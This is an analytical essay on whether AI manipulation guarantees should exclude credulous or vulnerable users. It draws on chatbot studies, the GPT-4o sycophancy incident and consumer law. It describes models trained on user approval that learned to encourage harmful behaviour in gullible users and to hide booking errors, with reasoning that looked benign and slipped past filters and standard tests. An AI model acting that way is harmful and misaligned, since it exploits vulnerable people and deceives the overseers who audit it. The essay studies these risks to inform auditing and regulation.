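The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to go with greater risk. These were vulnerability (such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or isolation), emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and a habit of treating it as an authority. A small model first removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. Where the potential for distortion was at least moderate, it also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

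| Rating | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
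| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these, and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. Signs of actual distortion were rarer, at 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, and the researchers found none for value judgements. The two rates are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to mention it.

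Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had moderate or severe potential for distortion. Among conversations with this potential, signs of actual distortion also became more common as vulnerability increased. This is the most direct evidence that vulnerable users run a higher risk.

Vulnerable users face higher risk, but that does not mean most of them come to harm. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 0.30% of conversations, while the three kinds of severe potential add up to about 0.14%. Even if every one of those cases involved a severely vulnerable user, more than half of the conversations with such users would have had none. By the same reasoning, at most about 3% of conversations with moderately or severely vulnerable users contained signs of actual distortion.

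To check these ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74.29% of the time and came within one level 96.29% of the time. A rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of three of the four possible answers, so the second figure is limited evidence of accuracy. The check for signs of actual distortion was more limited, since the researchers had only a handful of positive examples. The first filter also removed about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. With categories as rare as 1 in 1,300, even a low rate of false alarms could change the totals considerably.

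A bigger problem for the link with vulnerability is that the same model made both judgements from the same transcript. If a user says secret agents are following them, the model has a reason to rate them as vulnerable, and if the chatbot agrees with them, it also has a reason to find reality distortion. A long, emotional conversation also provides more material for both ratings than a short, practical one. The two ratings could therefore rise together even if vulnerable users were no easier to influence than anyone else.

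The subject of the conversation could have a similar effect. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People are also more likely to reveal a personal crisis when they talk about a relationship than when they fix a spreadsheet, so a user in crisis who asks only about a spreadsheet would appear stable. The study is observational and covers single conversations, so it can't show whether a user's distress preceded the chatbot's influence or resulted from it.

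Among the user-rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, those in which someone had apparently adopted a false belief received a higher share of positive ratings than average. People in that position are unlikely to report themselves as victims, so studies that rely on volunteers will miss them. In the same data, both vulnerability and the potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether more vulnerable people had started giving feedback or whether users had become more willing to talk about their troubles. If the mix of users is changing, a published figure for how many users a guarantee covers will go out of date.

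### Loneliness

Most of the evidence that lonely users are especially at risk comes from how some of them use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common kind of vulnerability involved isolation, relationship crises and conflicts with other people. Users who were strongly attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Some told it they had nobody else to talk to.

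Yet people who have other support can also depend heavily on AI. Among conversations with moderate or severe dependence, only about a quarter involved a user whose other sources of support had collapsed. Most of these users had some support, with gaps that the AI filled, and a smaller number had plenty.

Randomised trials can separate the effects of a chatbot from the reasons people turn to one. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of sustained AI use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found any discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being. This does not show that chatbots cause harm, though an average near zero could hide some people who gained and others who lost. Luettgau and colleagues also found that people readily follow personal advice from an AI.

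The chat logs do not establish cause and effect. Moore and colleagues found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic. Long hours with a chatbot can likewise result from isolation or cause it.

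### How far credulity and harm overlap

Credulous people and likely victims partly overlap. The best evidence of this overlap comes from users who treated Claude as an authority, the closest thing to credulity that Sharma and colleagues measured. Signs of actual distortion increased with all four amplifying factors, and the association was strongest for attachment and for treating the AI as an authority. How much people defer to a chatbot may therefore predict harm better than how much trouble they are in. The authority measure was rough, though, because it also picked up some users who made the AI call *them* "Master".

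Many people at risk are distrustful rather than credulous. Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. In the formula for belief change, a person with such a belief gives the conflicting evidence a weight near 0, which is the opposite of credulity. Sharma and colleagues describe users who suspected their relatives, coworkers or the government of plotting against them, asked Claude whether they were crazy, and took each confirmation as proof.

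A ceiling on credulity would not exclude such people. Suppose a user who thinks there is a 50% chance of a plot hears ten pieces of evidence for it and ten against, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction. The evidence cancels out, so the user should stay at 50%. If they give the evidence for the plot its proper weight of 1 but the evidence against it a weight of 0.5, they end at 88%. This user passes a ceiling of 1 because they never give any message too much weight, yet their belief is 38 points higher than the evidence supports.

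Other victims had no known history that would have suggested they were at risk. Moore and colleagues cite a case report by Pierre and colleagues of psychosis associated with AI use in a patient who had not been psychotic before. One of the 19 users in the chat logs was careful enough to show the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims, but the chatbot dismissed them. Even the ideal reasoners in Chandra and colleagues' simulations could become certain of a falsehood.

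Credulity also varies within the same person. The adults in the robot experiment resisted the machines, although other adults had earlier yielded to people on the same task. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that students who think they are good at mathematics will more strongly resist a robot's wrong solutions. If so, the same student might resist a robot's wrong answer in geometry but accept one in history. A bereavement or a break-up can also make almost anyone vulnerable for a while. A score that someone received when they signed up for a service may therefore not describe them later, when they need help.

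Even a group at much higher risk may contain only a minority of the victims. Moderately or severely vulnerable users accounted for about 2.1% of the conversations in Anthropic's data. If harm were ten times as likely in those conversations as in others, a ratio chosen only for illustration, they would make up about 18% of the harmful conversations. For them to make up half, harm would have to be about 47 times as likely. The ratio could come closer to 47 if training led a system to target the people who are easiest to influence.

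The proportions also depend on who uses the service. In a companionship app where vulnerable users had 20% of the conversations, the same tenfold risk would mean they had 71% of the harmful ones. A guarantee that left them out would miss most of the harm. On a general-purpose assistant, most of the harm would fall on people the guarantee might be meant to cover.

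## What does a system trained on approval do to users outside the guarantee?

If a system is trained on approval, leaving people out of a guarantee could concentrate manipulation on them as well as leave them unprotected. Many chatbots learn partly from users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, and training makes the replies that earned approval more likely. If manipulation wins approval from some users, and the guarantee rules it out only for covered ones, then the system can gain approval through manipulation only from the people outside.

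Let A(h, c) be the approval that a user of type h gives to conversation c. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest average A, and the guarantee requires that |b(h, c) − e(h, c)| ≤ τ for every h in the covered class. When the system can tell users apart, the best behaviour is to maximise approval within that tolerance for covered users and without that limit for everyone else.

A guarantee that allows the same conversations with every user gives those outside it some protection, because it rules out any lie that would move a covered user too far. But this protection is limited. Under a ceiling of 2, the system may still truthfully report the sleep trial, which takes a user with a weight of 10 to 98.3% certainty. If such users reward whatever makes them feel certain, training will favour messages like that report. Users outside the guarantee lack even this limited protection if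 the developer verifies only the conversations that covered users have.

Telling users apart matters because manipulating everyone rarely pays. Suppose a manipulative reply gains g units of approval from a user who falls for it and loses l units from one who doesn't. If p is the chance that a given user falls for it, the reply raises expected approval only when:

**p > l / (g + l)**

If g and l are equal, manipulation produces a net gain in approval only when p exceeds 50%. With 2% of users susceptible, manipulating every user would lose far more approval than it gained. But if a cue were more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest, p would be above 50% for the users who show it, and manipulating them would increase approval.

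### An experiment with 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test of this idea, in which chatbots were trained on the approval of simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, drinking or theft, and hopes for support | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
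| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and will enjoy it at first | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's leanings | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

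The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

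In those runs, every simulated user gave feedback that could reward harmful behaviour. That is implausible for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. So Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who approved of harmful encouragement, and a group who did not. The model saw notes on each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the other 98% appropriately.

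A model trained with 10% gameable users gave a restaurant owner opposite advice depending only on how the notes about him described him. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether he should take a small dose to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him that he needed the drug to keep his job. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it praised his three days off the drug and disputed that he needed it at all.

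The word "gullible" may have made gameable users too easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the red group even faster. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The model can therefore target users by a cue unrelated to credulity, and when the cue is poor, it also harms users who aren't gameable.

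The training contained no formal guarantee, but the ordinary users protected themselves by marking harmful replies down. A guarantee that covered only some users would affect training in much the same way, because only manipulation of the users it excluded would still be rewarded.

Standard tests detected little of the damage. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. When Williams and colleagues had models reason in writing before replying, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so anyone reading the reasoning would have found mostly kind intentions.

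Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model could still learn harmful habits from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them. The filter missed this even though it was given the tool's errors and instructed that hiding them was deceptive.

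### Simulated users and real ones

An obvious objection is that language models, not real people, gave this feedback, and the experimenters decided what those simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that keeps failing. They reply that the result needs only a small minority of real users to give similar feedback, and that some would because people like to have their views confirmed, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything the chatbot does. A few may even reward bad behaviour on purpose. Testing the idea on real users would have meant repeatedly giving them harmful chatbots, so Williams and colleagues instead cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human judgements can teach a model to mislead the people judging it.

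This answer is good about the feedback, since probably at least one person in fifty has at some point rewarded a chatbot for telling them what they wanted to hear. It is weaker about the cues, because the notes on the simulated users made it almost explicit which ones were gameable, and real users may not reveal this as reliably.

Meta has since trained a chatbot on real users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji from users, as about one in a thousand does. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.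 People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the share of this version's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, sometimes in conversations the user hadn't finished. Training on real reactions can therefore teach a chatbot to exploit the signal, and the effect is strongest in conversations where people are likely to bring their troubles. Han and colleagues did not test whether their chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

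The best-known case from a deployed product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

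The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The rollout finished on 25 April and the rollback began on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since called the launch a mistake and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials go well.

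OpenAI's account describes a general shift in tone and gives no sign that the update singled out susceptible people. But a trial that averages over all users would be even worse at detecting an update that did. If an update manipulated 2% of users, raising their approval from 50% to 100%, and changed nothing for anyone else, average approval would rise by one percentage point, which would look like a modest improvement.

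Harmful conversations can earn approval without any faulty update. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with Claude that had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. They also examined a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and can supply the reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher rating to the reply with more potential for distortion.

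The preference for agreeable replies depends heavily on who is judging them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often because agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer. It was 3.4 points among crowdworkers playing the part of users, and slightly negative in a project that recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values. The collections differ in other ways too, but these results give some reason to think that training on users' own approval is riskier than training on the judgement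 of recruited annotators.

### Can the system tell who is who?

A newer experiment shows what happens when the cues are missing. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be an empathetic listener for simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from zero to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and readers give a verdict.

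Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the posters whom readers had found at fault. Training without validation-seekers left that rate unchanged, but each 10-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The rate rose for everyone, including posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong. Theirs rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for posters who made no such request. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it had lowered its threshold for siding with any of them. Users' opening messages had given little indication of what they wanted, so training had rewarded the reply that worked best on average.

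When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly became lenient toward users seeking validation, rather than toward everyone. It judged validation-seekers not at fault at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were, and was stricter than the original model with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the general leniency, just as they had not detected the targeting in the 2024 experiment.

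Whether a manipulation guarantee helps the users it excludes depends on whether the system can identify them. If it can't, whatever it learns from them also shows up in how it treats covered users, where a verifier can find it and a limit can stop it. That limit then protects excluded users too, although it wasn't written for them. If the system can identify them, it may treat covered users better than before and easily satisfy the guarantee while harming everyone the guarantee excludes.

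Memory and user profiles make services more like the second case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training.

Many current models can also use a disclosed weakness against a customer when a business gives them a reason to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as company chat assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. In one, an airline passenger who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no hidden instruction, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it gave the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

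Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. Jiang and colleagues compared each customer in distress or money trouble with one who claimed to be calm or comfortably off. Across the nine open models, the hidden goal raised exploitation of distress by 6.7 percentage points more than in the matched cases, and of money trouble by 10.4 points more. Customers who admitted that they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know it, by 3.4 points, so the people a model exploits aren't necessarily credulous. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, which shows that such exploitation isn't inevitable. Because the models were following an instruction, the experiment shows that they can target vulnerable customers, but not that training on approval gives them an incentive to do so.

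### Naive receivers and Nigerian scammers

Economists have long modelled a "sender" who chooses what information to give a "receiver". A naive receiver doesn't always lose. In one example from *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024), a company that cares only about profit takes advice from a consultant who cares only about sustainability. The consultant wants some unprofitable projects to go ahead because they are sustainable. The company will follow a recommendation to continue only if it implies at least a 50% chance of profit.

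In this example, a rational company makes the right choice for itself 60% of the time, no more often than without advice, and the consultant gets the outcome she wants 95% of the time. A naive company treats profit and sustainability as unrelated, so it overestimates how often a sustainable project loses money. The consultant's recommendations have to be more informative about profit to persuade it. She recommends continuing 93% of the projects that are profitable but unsustainable, compared with 50% when advising the rational company. The naive company makes the right choice 64.3% of the time, and the consultant gets the outcome she wants 90.7% of the time.

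With other starting beliefs, the naive receiver can end up worse off. Senkov and Kerman prove that naivety helps exactly when it makes the receiver underestimate how often the two sides' interests coincide. Someone who assumes that a friendly chatbot shares their interests makes the opposite mistake, which never helps the receiver in this model. The model also assumes that the receiver understands how the sender chooses her messages, and most chatbot users lack that understanding.

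Fraud is a closer parallel to targeting. Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, treats everyone who answers the first email but never pays as a false positive who wastes the scammer's time. A ridiculous story about West African riches puts off all but the most gullible, so the people who do answer are the best prospects. In Herley's analysis, as victims become rarer, the share of them that the scammer can profitably attack drops sharply, so a tenfold fall in their density can mean a thousandfold fall in the number he finds. When victims are very rare, he can't make a profit unless he can pick them out accurately, and he can learn to do that only by finding many of them.

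Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may be copying a cheap, familiar format, while better-funded scammers make more money with other stories. This weakens Herley's explanation of the emails, but not the argument that rarity helps protect susceptible people by making them costly to find. Rarity protects them much less from a chatbot than from a scammer working by hand, because the chatbot already talks to everybody and users give it feedback for free.

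### How many conversations would an audit need?

An auditor who suspected targeting could read a random sample of conversations. If a share p of all conversations contains the harmful behaviour, a sample of n misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the auditor needs:

**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small**

This assumes that the auditor recognises every case. Jiang and colleagues trained software to detect exploitative replies. It missed about 14% to 30% of them when the customer had disclosed a vulnerability and fewer when the customer had not, possibly because sympathetic and exploitative replies share many of the same words. The last column shows the effect of missing 30% of cases.

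| Share of conversations affected | Sample needed if every case is recognised | Sample needed if 30% are missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 213 |
| 0.2% | about 1,500 | about 2,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,300 |
| 1 in 1,300 | about 3,900 | about 5,600 |

The 0.2% row converts 2% of users into a share of conversations, assuming that only a tenth of those users' conversations give the system anything to exploit and that all users talk equally often. The last row is the rate of severe reality distortion potential in Anthropic's data.

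An auditor can feasibly read 3,000 conversations, especially with software to help, but must separate real cases from false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations and real cases occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the sample will produce about 150 false alarms and contain about three real cases. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen users all turn out to be unaffected, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which still allows for almost 500,000 victims on a service with 500 million users.

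All of this depends on the auditor drawing the sample from all users. If the sample includes only users the guarantee covers, a system that harms only the other users will pass, no matter how large the sample is.

One bad reply doesn't prove targeting either, because a system may make the same mistake with everybody. Paired tests are better evidence. The auditor sends the same question twice, changes one detail about the user, and compares the answers, as Williams and colleagues did with the restaurant owner and Jiang and colleagues did with their matched customers. A few hundred pairs can reveal a difference that a random sample would almost never contain. But the auditor has to guess which detail to change, and few would think to change the user's favourite colour.

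## How has the law treated people who are unusually easy to mislead or harm?

This choice arose in consumer law long before chatbots existed. Whether an advertisement is deceptive usually depends on what it leads its audience to believe, so the ban on deceptive advertising is an effect-based specification, and someone has to decide whose beliefs count. Courts and regulators in the United States and Europe have given several answers, each of which implies a covered class, although no court has used the term.

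### The credulous multitude

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, polices deceptive business practices. Its mandate was at its broadest in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The company had sold about $1 million worth of a cosmetic called Rejuvenescence Cream with promises of youthful skin. It argued that there was no deception because no "straight-thinking person" would believe a cream could make them young again. The court replied that the law protected the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The FTC had to show only that the promises could deceive customers, not that they had.

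In *Belmont Laboratories v. Federal Trade Commission* (1939), the Third Circuit quoted former President William Howard Taft's warning that there are "none so credulous as sufferers from disease". On this view, illness can make a sensible person credulous for a time.

Protecting everyone, including the credulous, caused no difficulty in the cosmetics case because the claim was false. The company could comply by dropping the claim, and honest sellers could still make true ones. Protecting credulous people is harder when they misunderstand a true claim.

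### Danish pastry and the swimming aid

The FTC (1963) said that a claim does not become deceptive merely because an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it unreasonably. The case concerned Heinz Kirchner, who sold Swim-Ezy, an inflatable rubber bladder worn under a bathing suit. His advertisements called it invisible and promised that it would make anyone unsinkable. The FTC dismissed the charge about invisibility because few buyers would take the word literally. It noted that an American baker may sell Danish pastry under that name, even though a few misguided people may think it all comes from Denmark.

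The pastry argument is a legal version of the vacuity argument, because a seller who had to answer for every conceivable misreading could not safely say anything. The FTC avoided that result by leaving some customers out, but only for the misreading in question. The law still protects someone who is wrong about pastry against every other false claim, whereas a manipulation guarantee with a ceiling on credulity excludes the same person in every conversation.

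The FTC also made an exception for advertising aimed at a specially susceptible group, such as children, which it would judge by its effect on that group. It was much stricter about the claim that Swim-Ezy made people unsinkable. Two swimming instructors testified that some people float easily while others sink at once. Those who sink often include non-swimmers and people who fear the water, the customers Kirchner was trying to reach. The device could hold such a person's hips up and push their face under.

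Kirchner lost his appeal in *Heinz W. Kirchner, D.b.a. Universe Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1964). The Ninth Circuit held that even if most users would float, he could not tell everyone that they would, because the consequences for the rest "might be tragic". It also upheld an order requiring a warning in any advertisement that promised help with floating. A note in the package was not enough, because buyers might not read it.

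The two halves of the case suggest that the number of people a rule may leave unprotected should depend on how badly they could be harmed. Someone who misunderstands "invisible" may be a little embarrassed, but someone who misunderstands "unsinkable" can die. A guarantee against manipulation that covers the same percentage of users on every subject doesn't account for this difference. Excluding the most credulous 2% may be tolerable when the system recommends headphones but not when it talks to people about suicide.

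### The reasonable consumer

In the early 1980s, FTC chairman James Miller wanted a narrower standard for deception. He complained that the existing one prohibited practices that might mislead an unreasonable few, even when those practices could benefit most consumers. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) then set out the test it still uses. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if what it misleads them about matters to their choices.

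*The Federal Trade Commission's Evolving Deception Policy* (Karns, 1988) recounts that the committee rejected the letter it had asked for, having wanted a neutral account of existing law. The majority of commissioners adopted the new test anyway the next year, in a case against Cliffdale Associates, which had exaggerated how much petrol its engine valve would save. Karns doubts that the pastry case supports a reasonableness test, because the opinion in that case describes the FTC's job as protecting "the gullible and credulous" along with the cautious.

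All five FTC commissioners agreed that the valve advertisements were deceptive, but two attacked the new test in opinions published with the decision. Michael Pertschuk argued that it withdrew protection from anyone who acts unreasonably, which is how victims of fraud typically act. He wrote that some swindlers specialise in weakening the defences of normally cautious people, and that many victims readily admit afterwards that they behaved unreasonably. Patricia Bailey added that the older cases had protected even average consumers whose guard was down. Both preferred to ask whether a claim could mislead a substantial number of people in the seller's audience, without judging whether the victims had acted reasonably.

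The 1983 letter partly answers these objections. If a practice "affects or is directed primarily to" a particular group, the FTC judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. The letter's examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who might be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. According to a footnote, these are only examples, and who counts as a special audience depends on the facts of each case. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it, so a company that deliberately misleads gullible people can't easily defend itself by arguing that only they believed the claim.

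The presumption about intent gives less protection against a chatbot that learned from its users' ratings to flatter them, because perhaps nobody at the company intended anyone to believe the flattery. The FTC's trust in repeat business also suits chatbots poorly. The agency looks closely before bringing a case about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, since a seller who wants customers to return has little reason to deceive them. But in Anthropic's data, users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a potential for distortion, so wanting to return to a chatbot doesn't show that it has been honest.

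This test protects reasonable members of the audience, or of a special group within it. A lonely adult has a good claim to belong to such a group if he uses an app that its maker advertises as a cure for loneliness. If he uses a general-purpose assistant, the FTC might compare him with an ordinary user, and Pertschuk's worry then applies to him, even if he is cautious most of the time.

### How small is an insignificant minority?

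Another footnote in the 1983 letter states that misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough for deception. The FTC has never fixed a number. Preston and Richards (1986), in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, looked for one in cases where the parties had surveyed consumers. Some of the lowest figures were these:

| Product | Misleading message | Share of people surveyed | Deceptive? |
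|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone tyres | Tyres are free of defects and always safe | 15% | yes |
| Benrus watches | The price on the ticket is the usual retail price | 14% | yes |
| Rhodes painkiller | False claims about what it treats | 9% | yes |
| Firestone tyres | A further meaning that the FTC alleged | 1.4% | no |
| Hi-C fruit drink | The drink is equivalent to orange juice | 1 person in 13,000 | no |

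The advertising industry thought even the higher figures were too low. It paid for a study in which researchers showed 2,700 people in shopping malls short television clips, including advertisements, news and entertainment, and asked whether statements about the clips were true or false. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Preston and Richards read the industry as implying that 30% is the natural rate of error, so an advertiser should be held responsible only for confusion above that rate. The Firestone, Benrus and Rhodes cases would all have failed under that rule. But an average over all sorts of messages doesn't show that any particular misunderstanding is unavoidable, and a company has little excuse for leaving in a misunderstanding it could remove by changing a sentence.

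A small percentage of a chatbot's users can still be many people. In late 2025, 1.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users was about 11 million. The 2% of users who were gameable in Williams and colleagues' experiment falls between 1.4% and 9%, a range where the surveys give no clear precedent. Bailey described the old test as a flexible sliding scale rather than a strict count, so the FTC could decide that millions of people are significant whatever their percentage. A company could still cite the Firestone ruling against that decision.

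### Average and vulnerable consumers in Europe

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) uses the average consumer as its default legal benchmark, defined as someone who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This benchmark is not a statistical average, so national courts use their own judgement to decide how such a consumer would typically react. If a company directs a practice at a particular group, courts consider how the average member of that group would react.

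Unlike the American rules, Article 5(3) explicitly mentions credulity. It covers practices likely to distort the economic behaviour "only of a clearly identifiable group" whose members are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The company must also be able to foresee the effect. When these conditions hold, a court judges the practice from the perspective of the average member of the vulnerable group, even if the company was addressing the general public.

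The article appears to cover credulous people, but several parts of it could still leave many of them unprotected. It judges a practice by its effect on the group's average member, who may be much less susceptible than many of the others. Suppose that the members of a credulous group give the report of the sleep trial weights spread evenly from 1 to 3. The average member has a weight of 2 and stays just within the 10-point tolerance, while about 45% of the group exceeds it. The group must also be "clearly identifiable", but lonely or recently bereaved adults are scattered through the population and often hide how they feel. The European Union (2005) also preserved the "common and legitimate" practice of making exaggerated statements that are not meant to be taken literally, though credulous people are the most likely to believe them. The maker of a companion app might use this exception to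 defend a chatbot that tells a user it has missed him.

Foreseeability, however, should be fairly easy to prove against a large AI company. OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users may be in crisis, so it could hardly argue that such users were unforeseeable.

The EU's Court of Justice revisited the concept of the average consumer in November 2024, in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The court accepted that cognitive biases can affect even the average consumer. But the risk of a bias does not by itself mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour, according to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025). Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, points to another passage, where the court wrote that a practice escapes prohibition if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer".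 This repeats the pastry argument, but it is consistent with Article 5(3) if the court meant an isolated individual, and the article protects credulous people once they form a group that a company can foresee.

The ruling disappointed some who had hoped for a more realistic benchmark. Hinrichs and De Hert, in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call it a cautious update and note that critics think the model of a rational, informed consumer often ignores the power companies gain from designing the digital environment. The directive also covers only commercial practices that influence people's decisions about products, so a chatbot that convinces someone of a conspiracy theory without selling anything may fall outside it.

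### The AI Act's list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves out both the average-member test and the reference to credulity found in the 2005 directive. Article 5(1)(b), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or a specific group due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Because harm to a single person is enough, a victim with one of these vulnerabilities doesn't have to be typical of their group, so the Act protects such people more strongly than the directive does.

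Much therefore depends on who is on the list. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, include people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities under "social or economic situation". They also cover some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but leave out loneliness on the ground that anyone can experience it. Disability means a long-term impairment, which may include chronic depression but probably not three weeks of despair after a divorce. Thongbue Wongbandue, the retiree who died on his way to meet Meta's chatbot, could have claimed a place on the list because of his age and the effects of his stroke. A healthy man of 45 with nobody else to talk to would not qualify on either ground.

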